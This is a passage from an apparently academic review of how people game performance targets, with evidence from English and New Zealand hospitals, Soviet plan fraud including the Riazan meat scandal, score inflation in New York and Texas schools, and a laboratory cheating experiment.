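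Orders mattered here, as they did in Atlanta. Tenbensel and colleagues attribute the heaviest gaming more to senior managers than to the motives of doctors and nurses. Hospital 1's chief executive put direct pressure on emergency staff. At Hospital 2, a staff member described charge nurses scanning out patients who were still in the department, and thought the practice unsafe. Pressure from above was weaker at Hospital 3, and some clinicians there resisted it.

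England's later targets produced a different kind of clustering. The maximum wait fell to 18 weeks in 2008, and a standard introduced in 2012 required at least 92% of patients on a trust's list to have waited less than that. In *Targets*, Edwards and Black (2023) describe a study by Quinn and colleagues that found trusts clustered at the 92% threshold between 2015 and 2020, and take this as a sign that some trusts had put the target before clinical need.

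A cluster of trusts at the 92% target is weaker evidence of gaming than a cluster of ambulance times at their target. A trust at 91% has a reason to gain one more percentage point by whatever means it can, but a trust at 97% can also fall to 92% by letting its waits lengthen. The records were also unreliable. In January 2014 the National Audit Office reported that trusts measured waits inconsistently and recorded some times incorrectly.

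None of these studies measured management skill. Edwards and Black argue that hospitals without the skills or resources to redesign how they work may turn to gaming. This is plausible, but they give no data on it. The New Zealand interviews provide slight evidence of the opposite. Gaming at Hospital 4 rose sharply once its senior managers became more engaged and made the target a priority for the whole hospital, so good organisation may have helped both the real work and the gaming.

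Star ratings can't measure skill, because gaming could raise them. Bevan and Hood also cite a study that found no link between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult critical care. A proper test would rate hospital managers' skill before a target took effect, and then compare managers who were equally far from meeting it.

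## Soviet plan fulfilment and the skill of concealment

Hospital staff could often fake a waiting time by entering a different number, and the patient might never know. Faking output was harder for a Soviet factory because a customer was usually waiting for the goods. The factory needed the customer, and often local officials, to keep quiet. If skill matters anywhere, it should matter here, although the skill consisted mostly of contacts and organisation.

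### The manager's position

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set priorities, and planners turned them into output quotas for ministries and regions, which divided the quotas among factories and farms. Managers' rewards and reputations depended on the ratio of output to plan. Harrison's *Forging Success* (2009) takes its figures for these rewards from *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), by the American economist Joseph Berliner, which drew on interviews with Soviet emigrants. A director whose monthly output fell 1% short of plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200%. The rest of the management team shared the gains, so they had a reason to help.

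Even a good director would sooner or later fall short. Planned deliveries of materials might not arrive, and the ministry might raise the quota without warning. Doing too well was also risky, because of what economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose a factory can make 110 units against a plan of 100. If it reports 110, the next plan may be 110, and the director will lose the bonus the first time steel arrives late. It is safer to report 101 and keep the rest in reserve. False gains in Atlanta raised later targets in the same way.

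Harrison found signs of this caution in archival records of plan fraud. In the 16 cases where the claimed result is known, the lowest claim was 100% of plan and the median was 100.9%, despite generous rewards for going further.

The emigrants Berliner interviewed said managers hoarded materials and labour, sent well-connected fixers to find supplies, and rushed to finish the quota in the last days of the month, which Russians called storming. Managers also frequently "prolonged the day", counting output from the first days of the next month towards the current month's plan. Few risked inventing a figure outright, which was a serious crime. In the 1980s Stephen Shenfield and Philip Hanson heard much the same from former Soviet statisticians, who said padding was widespread but seldom large.

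Emigrants were mostly junior staff who often knew of such practices only at second hand, and some of what they described may have been a cover story. In an earlier draft of the study, Harrison points out that storming and prolonging the day look identical in the official figures. If a factory reports its July plan complete on 31 July but spends the first half of August finishing it, its recorded output for early August will be close to zero, as though the workers had been idle.

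### Two sets of cases

The archives hold direct records of padding, which Russians called *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison's first set of cases comes from a crackdown on plan fraud. In July 1946 the government issued a secret decree ordering the courts to stop being lenient, and they held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947. The justice ministries of the Soviet republics summarised 59 of these for Moscow. Russia held 121 of the trials but described only about a quarter of them, probably the more serious or complex ones.

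The second set comes from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. It looked into 101 complaints of plan fraud committed between 1943 and 1962, and upheld 88. By the late 1950s the commission was receiving more than 10,000 petitions of all kinds a year and investigating about 1,000, but nobody knows how it chose which ones to investigate.

The average fraud was 25% of the plan in the 10 trials that recorded a percentage and 22% in the 29 party investigations that did. A few very large frauds raise these averages, and the medians were 22% and 16%. Very small frauds are almost absent, with only about a tenth of the party cases of known size involving less than 3.4% of the plan. Harrison concludes that small frauds were far more common than large ones but almost never reached the files, which would explain why the archives differ from the interviews.

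Contacts may have affected how managers were punished when caught. The fifth of the population living closest to Moscow accounted for half the party investigations but fewer than a tenth of the trials. Most people convicted in the trials went to prison and four were sentenced to death, while four out of five party cases ended in a transfer or something milder. Harrison suspects that managers near the capital had better protection from the courts, though he notes that people who lived nearby also had more reason to send their complaints to Moscow. If he is right about protection, well-connected managers could game the plan more safely, even if their false accounts were clumsy.

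### A ladder of methods

Harrison sorts the party cases by what the manager used to fill the gap between real output and the plan.

| Method | What filled the gap | Cases | Average fraud, as share of a year's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | Stocks, workers or land concealed from planners | 5 | 3% |
| Borrowing from next month | Unfinished output reported as finished | 21 | 7% |
| Simple fraud | Substandard or imaginary goods | 15 | 17% |
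| Joint ventures | Sales on paper, or the same goods sold twice | 23 | 18% |

Another 31 cases didn't fit a category, and some involved more than one method. The averages are rough, since they come from 1, 12, 4 and 9 cases respectively.

Hidden reserves were the safest method, because nobody outside the enterprise had to take part. One cotton farm in Uzbekistan overstated its yields by growing part of its crop on land it hadn't declared. In all five known cases, an insider informed on a manager who was also guilty of something else, such as corruption or nepotism, so managers who only hid reserves probably went unpunished.

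A factory needed its customer's help to count next month's output towards this month's plan. Tank factory no. 255, in the Urals city of Cheliabinsk, reported on 31 August 1943 that it had fulfilled its August plan. It finished that plan on 15 September, so at the end of September it still had 44% of the September plan to complete. The regional party secretary for the tank industry told the director to finish by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3% for September, a figure it actually reached on 15 October.

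The factory made a full month's output between 15 September and 15 October, so it was keeping pace with the plan but running two weeks late. To report honestly again, it would have had to make six weeks' output in a month or admit to missing a target. Otherwise it had to repeat the lie every month. The scheme probably failed because the factory won third prize in a national competition, and the workers, who knew it hadn't earned the prize, began to complain.

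In *pripiski (plan fraud)*, Harrison (2016) explains that a customer would sign for goods that hadn't arrived because it needed the supplier's goodwill and feared even worse service in future. A director whose customers depended on the factory could therefore get their signatures without being especially clever.

Simple fraud worked only if the customer couldn't complain or didn't notice. In the last days of 1960, Cheliabinsk's leaders accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished although they lacked floors, plastering, water or heating, and some had no roof. The residents complained, and the press took up their case.

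Joint ventures were the most elaborate schemes, and nearly all were in the countryside. In 1960 the farming provinces of western Ukraine were supposed to send 607,000 tons of potatoes to the industrial east. By 1 November they were 147,000 tons short, and the Ukrainian government decided to accept storage certificates, which were promises to deliver the potatoes in spring. On 12 November the leaders of Ovruch district met the managers of the local collective farms and issued receipts for 2,000 tons. The state procurement office paid the farms 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles. If the potatoes didn't arrive, the farms would have to buy them back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton.

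In spring the potatoes were gone, and the farms paid the office 1.4 million rubles. On paper the farms had met their plan and the office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the proper margin, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and eastern Ukraine had gone without the potatoes. The investigators named five people, including two party officials and two government officials. The higher authorities had made this fraud much easier by letting a promise count as a delivery.

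In a carousel, the goods existed but the state bought them more than once. Krasnyi Kholm, a district north of Moscow, was short of its 1958 plan for 38.4 tons of dairy products. Officials had a dozen farm managers pool their cash and send agents to buy butter in the shops of Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. A consumer organisation issued travel passes, and the agricultural inspectorate told farm accountants not to interfere. The operation brought in 1.5 tons, about 4% of the plan.

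Each step up the ladder seems to require more organisation. Joint ventures involved more than 12 people on average, compared with at most about five for the other methods. But the kind of shortfall also influenced the choice of method. A factory can finish a tank two weeks late, but a farm whose potato crop has failed can't grow another in November. Farm managers may have turned to joint ventures because the simpler methods were useless to them, rather than because they were better organisers than factory directors.

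The largest schemes were not always the best hidden. In 1960 a fraud in Mordovia, a region south-east of Moscow, involved 76 people, including 39 farm managers and 24 local officials. Harrison thought some conspiracies were so blatant that they were bound to be discovered.

The offenders varied widely in ability. Some were well organised and hid poor results to win bonuses and a good reputation. Others used plan fraud to cover embezzlement, and a third group had risen to jobs beyond their ability and lied to hide the chaos. At the Stepan Razin brewery in Leningrad, party investigators found habitual drunkenness from the shop floor to the manager's office, as well as theft, breakages and serious accidents. Its managers were evidently better at meeting the plan on paper than at running the brewery. They sold 1.7 million rubles' worth of malt to a neighbouring brewery and bought a similar amount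 back, so that both breweries could count a sale. This and a trick with unfinished malt were worth only 1 to 2% of each brewery's quarterly plan, but they took both just past 100%.

### Equal cheating or tauter plans

If pressure drives gaming, Soviet managers should have padded their reports more when plans were harder to meet. The British economist Alec Nove thought they padded about as much in one year as in another. His 1956 law of "equal cheating" let Western economists use Soviet growth rates even if they distrusted the totals. Suppose real output rises from 100 to 110. If managers add 5% in both years, reported output goes from 105 to 115.5, and growth is 10% either way. If padding rises from 5% to 10%, reported output goes from 105 to 121, and growth appears to be about 15%.

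The American economist Gregory Grossman replied that economists had accepted the law because it was convenient and they had no alternative. He and Shenfield suggested that padding might vary with plan tension, which is how ambitious a plan is compared with what the enterprise can produce.

The party cases don't fit well with the idea of equal cheating. They come in three waves, with peaks during the war, in 1952 and in 1960, and fall to almost nothing after each. The waves could reflect more fraud or more policing. Harrison argues for more fraud, because a crackdown should bring in petty cases that investigators used to ignore. The average value of the frauds should then fall as the number of cases rises. Instead, each extra case in a year went with an increase of more than 10% in the average value. The control commission also admitted in 1961 that it had neglected warnings about fraud in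 agriculture.

This is reasonable evidence, but Harrison counts cases by the year of the offence. Investigators began looking harder in late 1960, when a national scandal over meat set off inquiries in many regions. Many of the frauds they found in 1961 would have dated from 1960 and would appear as a peak in that year. Inquiries into a scandal of that size would also tend to find large frauds, which weakens the argument from value. Harrison conceded in the earlier draft that waves of detection are hard to tell apart from waves of offending.

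Even if fraud came in waves, tension may not explain them. In 2016 Harrison judged that Shenfield was on the right track, but the archival study found no obvious trigger for the waves in economic conditions. The economy was unusually stable in the late 1950s, when the largest wave was building. Harrison suggests that managers copied one another because they could see others getting away with it, and that a stable economy gave them less reason to fear that a bad year would expose them.

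But a stable economy can still have impossible targets. In December 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which meant raising national deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. The last wave contained many more rural joint ventures than the earlier ones, as we would expect if tension had risen most on the farms. The timing supports Shenfield's theory, but nobody has compared the plans of individual farms or factories with what they could produce, so it is largely untested.

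### Networks that escaped detection

Harrison looks for signs of skill in the number of people accused in each case. A manager acting almost alone has nobody to back up the story when inspectors visit. A slightly larger group can include the customer, the accountant and a local official, who will vouch for one another. If the group gets too big, somebody will feel cheated or frightened and tell the authorities. Medium-sized networks should therefore be the best at avoiding detection, and so should be underrepresented in the files.

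Of the 59 trials, Harrison counts 37 with one or two defendants, only six with three to five, and five with six to 12. The party cases also have a long tail, with networks of 64 and 76 people. A statistical test rejected a log-normal distribution, a common pattern with many small values and a few large ones, for the sizes in both sets. Harrison infers that the missing medium-sized groups escaped.

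The argument is ingenious but weak. The trial counts add up to 48 cases instead of 59, so the gap in the middle may be much smaller than it looks. In the party files the middle isn't empty, since 34 of the 86 cases had three to five people. We also have no reason to think that the sizes of all networks, caught and uncaught, would follow a log-normal curve. Case sizes bunch at one, two and three people, and this alone can make a set of cases fail a test for log-normality.

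The number of defendants may not measure the size of the network. Prosecutors might charge a director and an accountant but not the party secretary, and party officials made up only about 1% of those on trial, compared with roughly 14% of those accused in the party's own investigations. A case with two defendants could therefore involve a medium-sized network with good protection. Well-organised groups were plausibly harder to catch, but the gap in Harrison's data doesn't establish that they were. If they were, detection bias would hide the most skilled of them.

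### The Riazan meat campaign

Riazan, a farming region south-east of Moscow, caused the national scandal over meat. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) reconstructs the affair from party records. Aleksei Larionov had run the region's party organisation since 1948 and was a rising figure whom Khrushchev admired. On 30 December 1958 the region pledged to deliver 75,000 tons of meat in 1959, although its official plan was 51,000. Three days later an envoy arrived from Moscow and asked, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf, for 150,000. Larionov agreed, and within days the promise was on the front page of *Pravda*, the party newspaper.

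In December 1959 Riazan announced that it had delivered all 150,000 tons, but the true figure was about 60,000. Investigators estimated that the region had bought another 39,500 tons in markets and shops, many of them outside Riazan, and submitted the meat as its own. It had also counted 31,200 tons of cattle that were supposedly still being fattened on farms, some of which didn't exist. A further 16,800 tons came from carousels and false receipts, which Gorlizki thinks is an underestimate. Together with the genuine 60,000 tons, these amounts come to 147,500 tons.

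Riazan's real deliveries in 1959 were above its original plan of 51,000 tons. Farms achieved this partly by slaughtering animals they needed for breeding, so they might have struggled to repeat it. The region had a shortfall because Larionov had promised more than it could deliver. Even the first pledge of 75,000 tons would have left it 15,000 tons short.

Khrushchev chose Riazan to triple its meat deliveries because it had apparently just tripled its milk production. Several local officials later said that the milk figures had also been false, and that cheating had spread from about 1954. If so, Larionov's skill at faking milk figures helped earn the region the reputation that led to the impossible request for meat. A statistician who found that Riazan fell far short of its target and cheated heavily might attribute the cheating to pressure and miss that skill had helped create the pressure.

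Ambition doesn't explain everything, since refusing a request from Khrushchev would have been dangerous and Larionov may not have felt free to say no. But he went on to promise 200,000 tons for 1960 while his officials were still scouring the region for the last of its livestock. This was the opposite of the usual caution about the ratchet, because Larionov was competing to be a national example and a modest result wouldn't have made him one.

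Larionov's subordinates had less choice. Officials from a special "meat commission" telephoned district leaders at four or six in the morning to demand more. When the head of the region's accounting office raised the question of deception, Larionov threatened to throw him out of the window. As in Atlanta, the person at the top set the result that the people below had to produce.

Gorlizki argues that fear alone couldn't have produced fraud on this scale. Carousels needed farms, shops, procurement offices and accountants to tell the same story, so the officials who organised them had to trust one another. The five districts with the most false receipts all had leaders whom Larionov had known and promoted for years. These districts accounted for about 38% of the region's false receipts, but also for about 27% of its reported meat, so their size explains part of this.

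These men were good at dealing with informers. In April 1960 a procurement official in one of the five districts wrote to Khrushchev to ask where the meat was. The district leader called a meeting at which 13 speakers attacked the official as a drunkard and a degenerate, and he collected more than 60 signatures denying the allegations. The official backed down. When two statisticians came from Moscow in October 1959 to look into a suspicious jump in deliveries, Larionov had them recalled.

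To separate the effect of the network from that of pressure, Gorlizki compares Riazan with Kirov, another farming region competing for the meat title. Kirov's leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was at least as harsh as Larionov, but he kept dismissing people. In 1954–55 he replaced 40 district party leaders in a region with 42 districts. In Riazan, 15 of 18 district leaders who were Larionov's protégés kept their posts from 1956 to 1960, though this high share partly reflects Gorlizki's decision to look at protégés.

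| Tons, 1959 | Riazan | Kirov |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deliveries | 150,000 | about 97,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought in | 39,500 | about 37,000 |
| Cattle counted but left on farms | 31,200 | 3,100 |
| Carousels and false receipts | 16,800 | under 1,000 |

The two regions bought in nearly the same amount, which was expensive and against the spirit of the campaign but legal. They differed enormously in their use of riskier methods. Pressure seems to have been enough to make officials game the target lawfully, while large-scale falsification also required colleagues who would protect them. In Kirov, officials could expect punishment instead. When allegations surfaced in 1960, Pcheliakov purged the senior party officials of one district and urged the prosecutor to bring criminal charges.

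Two regions are too few to settle the question, and their shortfalls may not have been equal. Riazan publicly promised 150,000 tons for 1959, while Kirov's wildest pledges, of 130,000 and then 180,000 tons, were for 1960. Kirov's false receipts stayed below 900 tons in the first half of 1960, but Riazan did much of its worst cheating just before the December deadline. By December 1960, Kirov was already in the middle of its own scandal.

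Poor detection is less likely to explain Kirov's low figures. Moscow received 5,281 complaints from the region in 1960, many of them about Pcheliakov's leadership, and his opponents began their own inquiries into false reporting before Moscow did. In Riazan, outsiders did most of the investigating. Larionov killed himself in September 1960, on the eve of his dismissal. The party expelled five leading officials, but nobody went on trial.

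*The Economy of Illusions* (Khlevniuk, 2011) examines cheating under Khrushchev as a way for the lower levels of the economy to adapt to the system. Harrison makes a similar point about Riazan. If the region had tried to meet its promise honestly, it would have slaughtered even more of its herds, leaving consumers worse off in later years. By that reasoning, faking the meat did less damage than honestly trying to deliver it would have done.

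## Schools that manipulate without being threatened

In Chicago, Atlanta, English hospitals and Soviet factories, at least some of the people who manipulated results had reason to fear missing a target. But schools have also manipulated results without such a threat. Teachers in New York City's high schools inflated pupils' exam scores for years, whether or not their schools were in trouble, and fairly successful schools in Texas kept weak pupils out of the official results to win a better rating.

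### The missing scores in New York

In the 2000s, high school pupils in New York State had to pass the Regents Examinations in English, maths, science, American history and global history to graduate. A score of 65 out of 100 counted towards a standard diploma, and 55 towards a lower one that the state was phasing out. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers. In maths and science, they had to re-mark any paper that scored between 60 and 64, so they knew which pupils had narrowly failed.

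Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, measured how often teachers lifted scores over the pass marks of 55 and 65. They had no record of the original marks, so they looked for a pile-up of scores at the pass marks, as inspectors had done with English ambulance times at eight minutes. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of papers at each score, excluding scores near the pass marks, and used it to predict how many papers would have received the excluded scores without manipulation.

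Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 papers at each score from 60 to 65, but there are only 600 at each score from 60 to 64 and 3,000 at 65. Then there are 2,000 too few papers below the pass mark and 2,000 too many at it. Dividing 2,000 by the 6,000 papers expected in the range gives a manipulation rate of 33%. Dee and colleagues estimated the actual rate at 43.9% of papers in the range, or about 6% of all papers, across 1.6 million core exams taken between 2004 and 2010. Andrews (2016) reports that pupils were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

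Second marking can legitimately catch something the first marker missed. Honest corrections would lower some scores and raise others well past the pass mark of 65, but in maths and science almost all the extra papers were at exactly 65.

English provides a neater test because one more point on an essay usually added four points to the final score, which took a paper from 61 to 65 but from 60 only to 64. Honest re-marking would therefore have moved some papers from 60 to 64, partly filling the gap there. But 64 was at least as empty as the scores just below it. Teachers seem to have left papers at 60 alone because those papers needed two changes to pass. The state's tests for younger pupils also had important cutoffs, but outside staff marked them and their scores showed no jump.

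### Accountability, bonuses and graduation

If pressure on schools caused teachers to raise scores, they should have raised more of them where the school had more at stake. Dee and colleagues made four comparisons. The percentages are shares of papers in the range around the pass marks.

| Comparison | More pressure on the school | Less pressure on the school |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability rules | in force, 2008–2010: 42.4% | not yet in force, 2001 and 2002: 60.0% |
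| Federal progress target in the previous year | missed: 44.1% | met: 43.8% |
| City's grade for the school in the previous year | D or F: 43.4% | A or B: 42.1% |
| Bonus of up to $3,000 per staff member | offered: 41.3% | not offered: 44.2% |

The bonus comparison is the most convincing because it comes from a randomised experiment. It is still imperfect because the bonus also depended on attendance and course credits, and a few raised scores might not have earned it. The comparison over time is weaker. Part of the fall from 60% to 42.4% probably happened because the mark of 55 mattered less as the state phased out the lower diploma.

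That change suggests that teachers were responding to the stakes for pupils rather than for the school. Manipulation at 55 faded as the mark stopped mattering for graduation. Nearly everyone now needed a 65, and by June 2010 teachers were raising more than 60% of the papers in the range at that mark.

Teachers also raised scores on exams that pupils didn't need to pass to graduate. In chemistry, physics and advanced maths, which pupils took to earn a more prestigious diploma, teachers raised about 37% of the papers just below 65.

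High schools whose pupils had arrived with low scores raised 6.9% of all papers, while those with stronger intakes raised 3.4%, but the weaker schools had more papers near the pass mark. Among those papers, the difference mostly disappeared, so the overall gap does little to support the pressure hypothesis. The share of these papers that schools raised ranged from about 24% at the 10th percentile to about 56% at the 90th, and hardly any school had a rate close to zero. Pupils' poverty and race explained little or none of the variation.

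### Leniency and local custom

Dee and colleagues think teachers most likely wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing, but they infer this mainly by ruling out other motives and admit they can't settle the question. There is also some direct evidence. Teachers were less likely to raise a narrow fail if the pupil had a record of bad behaviour or more than 20 absences. When the researchers shuffled these records among pupils at the same school, the gap vanished, so it came from schools treating their own pupils differently. Such leniency can become favouritism, and teachers also raised a smaller share of narrow fails for Black and Hispanic pupils, partly because of which schools those pupils attended.

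A school's leniency depended heavily on who did the marking. A school that raised many scores in one subject didn't necessarily do so in another, and most correlations between subjects were below about 0.3. The exception was a correlation of 0.78 between the two history exams, which the same teachers probably marked.

Staff turnover shows the same thing. Suppose one school's maths department had a manipulation rate 10 percentage points higher than another's in 2004–2006. The estimates imply that the gap would still have been about 9 points in 2007–2009 if all the teachers in both departments had stayed, but less than 1 point if they had all left.

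This could mean that some teachers are more lenient than others, or that colleagues who mark together develop a shared custom. The skill hypothesis, that some are better at finding an extra mark, seems less likely, because adding a point to an essay takes very little skill and changes in teachers' average experience didn't alter the result. No one disguised the pattern either, and it was obvious to anyone who plotted the scores.

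Manipulation did depend partly on how easy it was, and was somewhat lower in maths and science, where multiple-choice questions carried more weight. A teacher can persuade herself that an essay deserves another point, but changing a wrong multiple-choice answer to a right one is plainly forgery. The June 2001 chemistry exam had only multiple-choice questions, and the jumps at its pass marks were much smaller than in similar exams, though still visible.

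Swedish teachers seem to have been more selective in their leniency. Diamond and Persson (2016), in *The Long-term Consequences of Teacher Discretion in Grading of High-stakes Tests*, found similar clusters in maths scores. The teachers raised the results of pupils who had done badly on the day, and didn't discriminate by sex or immigrant status. If a good pupil has a headache during the test, a higher grade may describe her ability better than her real score does, so it is debatable whether the teacher has gamed anything. But a teacher who corrects for bad luck but not good luck, and only near a pass mark, will still make the class as a whole look better than it is.

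Teachers may also manipulate scores out of laziness. Dee and colleagues cite a study of southern Italy by Angrist, Battistin and Vuri, who attribute manipulation in small classes to teachers shirking when they copied pupils' answers onto the official sheets. By contrast, an incentive scheme for teachers in Israel had no effect on manipulation.

### How the practice ended

The Wall Street Journal published an exposé in February 2011, based on state data it had shared with the researchers. A state official then admitted to The New York Times that the education department had known about the odd distribution for some time. In May the state ordered schools to stop re-marking papers that had narrowly failed. The next year, about half the city's high schools tried having teachers from other schools mark their June papers at central sites, and by June 2013 all of them did. The table shows the share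 of papers that teachers raised in the range around 65.

| June exams | Schools that tried central marking in 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the exposé | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, after the ban on second marking | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, central marking in some schools | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | none | none |

Most of the manipulation stopped in 2011, although teachers were still marking their own school's papers. Because the ban and the publicity came within months of each other, teachers may have stopped either because they learned that a custom they had thought acceptable was not, or because they feared getting caught. The rest of the manipulation stopped only when teachers lost access to their own pupils' papers.

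The reforms also let Dee and colleagues estimate how a raised score affected a pupil. They compared the change in outcomes after 2011 for pupils who scored around 65 with the change for pupils who scored safely above it. Of every 100 pupils whose scores teachers had raised, about 50 would otherwise have resat the exam, passed and graduated with the standard diploma. Another 23 would not have graduated either way.

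About 17 graduated only because a teacher had raised their score. About 10 were harmed, because without the higher score they would have studied more, passed the resit and gone on to take the courses for an advanced diploma, most likely in maths. The second estimate is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 10 either way. Across the city, the practice added roughly 1,000 graduates a year.

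Results from other countries suggest that leniency can help weak or poor pupils. Dee and colleagues report that the Swedish pupils with inflated scores got between half a year and a year more education. In Romania, cameras in exam rooms reduced fraud but also made it harder for poor pupils to get into college.

### Texas schools within reach of a better rating

People in New York raised scores without the prospect of a reward, but Texas offered one, and some schools found a lawful way to get it. From 1993 the state rated its high schools Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary, mainly by how many tenth graders passed exams in reading, writing and maths. A school's rating depended on its lowest pass rate in any subject for any sizeable group, such as Hispanic or poor pupils, and that rate was almost always in maths. To be Acceptable, a school needed a pass rate of 25% in 1995,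 rising by five points a year to 50% in 2000. To be Recognized, it needed 70% at first and 80% from 1998.

In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed about 888,000 pupils who entered ninth grade between 1995 and 1999. They used pupils' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores to predict each school's pass rate. A school with a predicted rate of 35% would have been fairly safe from the lowest rating in 1996, when the requirement was 30%. When the requirement rose to 35% in 1997, the school would have had an even chance of getting the lowest rating, and by 1998 it would very probably have received it. The researchers could therefore compare pupils at the same school in years when its rating was in doubt and years when it wasn't.

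Most of the effects were on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam. The table compares their outcomes with those of similar pupils in years when their school's rating was not in doubt.

| Pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School at risk of Low-Performing | School within reach of Recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +4.7 points | no clear change |
| Newly in special education by tenth grade | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |
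| Maths courses completed, out of four | +0.07 | −0.11 |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at about age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

Schools under threat mostly responded by teaching their weak pupils more maths, and those pupils were still better off years later. The estimated gain in maths passes falls from 4.7 to 1.5 points if the predictions account for changes in each year's intake, but the benefits at college and the harm in schools seeking promotion appear either way. As a check, the analysis was repeated for groups that would have put a rating in doubt but were slightly too small to count, and it showed almost no effect.

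### Exempting weak pupils

Texas didn't count special education pupils' scores towards a school's rating, and these pupils could graduate without passing the exam. Cullen and Reback found in 2006 that Texas schools used special education placement to protect their ratings. In the schools that Deming and colleagues studied, the increase of 2.4 percentage points in placement at schools within reach of a higher rating more than doubled the usual rate of about 2%. When the researchers controlled for placement, the harm to weak pupils' later lives disappeared. This suggests that placement caused the harm, perhaps because these pupils took easier courses, although the pupils schools chose may have differed in other ways.

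Deming and colleagues argue that both kinds of school did what was easiest for them. Schools at risk of the lowest rating had about 212 pupils in a year group on average, and 44% of their pupils were poor. Just over half had passed eighth-grade maths. Schools close to a higher rating had year groups of about 114, in which 84% had passed, so exempting a few pupils could change the rating.

The arithmetic of pass rates also favours exemption in strong schools. If a share p of pupils pass and the school needs T, it has to exempt a share of

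1 − p/T.

Suppose two schools with 100 pupils each are both 10 percentage points short of their target pass rates. The first has 70 passes and needs 80%, which it can reach by exempting 13 failing pupils, since 70 out of 87 is just over 80%. The second has 40 passes and needs 50%, so it would have to exempt 20. Either school could instead teach 10 more pupils to pass. Exemption is therefore a closer substitute for teaching at the stronger school, even if its staff are no more cunning.

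### Concentrating on pupils near the pass mark

A pass rate also gives teachers a reason to focus on pupils near the pass mark. In Texas, where the pass mark was 70, raising a pupil's score from 69 to 70 added a full pass to the school's rating, while raising one from 40 to 65 added nothing. Neal and Schanzenbach found in 2010 that test-based accountability leads some teachers to target pupils close to the threshold.

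Statewide figures show why schools under threat would concentrate on pupils who had failed before. About 90% of pupils who had passed both eighth-grade exams passed tenth-grade maths on time, but only 40% of those who had failed one did. Better teaching could therefore add at most 10 passes per 100 pupils in the first group, compared with 60 in the second.

Giving some pupils extra help neglects the others if it takes help away from them, but the pupils who get it do learn, so their higher scores aren't false. In the threatened Texas schools, pupils who had passed before lost little. Pupils far below the pass mark may still have lost out, but the study can't show whether they did because it groups them with pupils who had only just failed.

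### Do strong schools bend rules while weak ones falsify?

Falsification rose most in weak classrooms in Chicago, while stronger schools in Texas made more use of exemptions. These findings could mean that able staff exploit the rules while struggling staff change students' answers, but they don't establish it.

Evidence from Florida suggests that pressure contributes to manipulation. Figlio and Getzler's *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (2002) found that after the state introduced a new test, schools reclassified more poor and low-scoring pupils as disabled, which removed their scores from the school's results. According to NBER's *How School Administrators Cheat the Accountability Rules*, the data covered six large counties and up to 4.1 million pupils. The practice was concentrated in low-income schools close to failing, and the published version of the study reports that high-poverty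 schools did significantly more of it than affluent ones. Weak schools can therefore use the exemption rules to their advantage too, though whether they do may depend on how many pupils they would need to exempt.

None of these studies tests the idea directly. Deming and colleagues come closest, because they compare stronger and weaker schools under one set of rules, but they didn't look for altered answer sheets. Their stronger schools were those with higher-scoring pupils, which is weak evidence that the staff understood the regulations better, and a principal had to know only one rule to use the exemption. A proper test would measure what staff knew beforehand, then look for both exemptions and altered answer sheets in the same schools.

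### Whether hope of promotion is pressure

A defender of the pressure hypothesis could reply that the Texas schools were under pressure to reach the higher rating they had missed. Newspapers published the ratings in full-page spreads, and highly rated schools could receive up to $5,000. Missing the rating could also threaten principals' jobs. In a survey that Deming and colleagues cite, several principals said they would lose their contracts without a high rating.

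This is a fair objection, and in the fixed-target model it makes no difference whether B is a prize or a penalty avoided. The Texas schools had a shortfall and something to gain. They are evidence against the narrower idea that gaming comes from desperation, and against the idea that more pressure always means more gaming. A school at the bottom risked an official evaluation, layoffs and even closure, though the state rarely used the harshest sanctions. A school seeking promotion formally had less at stake, yet it exempted more pupils. How hard it was to exempt enough pupils explains this better than the size of the threat.

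The New York teachers are harder to fit into the model, because they could change the scores but it was their pupils who fell short and had most at stake. The model still fits if a teacher counts a pupil's gain as partly her own, and it then correctly predicts that she will help pupils just below the pass mark. But this kind of pressure has little to do with how the authorities treat schools, so milder penalties for a school would not stop a teacher from raising a pupil's 64 to a pass.

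## Experiments and company studies that measure ability and pressure separately

Most of the field evidence can't show whether people cheated because they were poor at their jobs or because their jobs were hard. In an experiment, researchers can measure how well each person does a task, vary the pressure, and compare people's reported results with their actual results.

### Good and poor performers under competition

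Schwieren and Weichselbaumer (2007), in *Does competition enhance performance or cheating?*, had students at a Barcelona university solve computer mazes for 30 minutes and write down how many they had solved. The instructions prohibited using two of the game's buttons, one that solved a maze automatically and one that showed wrong turns. Students could also switch to easier mazes or write down a false total. A hidden program took a screenshot at every mouse click, producing full records for 65 students.

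About half the students earned €0.30 a maze. The others competed in groups of six. The student who reported the most mazes in each group earned €1.80 a maze on top of a €3 attendance fee, and the other five earned only the fee. Reporting 30 mazes was therefore worth €9 under the first scheme, and either €54 or nothing extra under the second.

Competition hardly changed the overall share of students who cheated (37.5% without it and 42.4% with it), but it seems to have affected good and poor performers differently. The table divides the students at the median of 27 mazes solved.

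| | Paid per maze | Competing |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performers who cheated | 4 of 14 (29%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Good performers who cheated | 8 of 18 (44%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Average exaggeration, poor performers | 1.9 mazes | 4.9 mazes |
| Average exaggeration, good performers | 0.9 mazes | 0.8 mazes |

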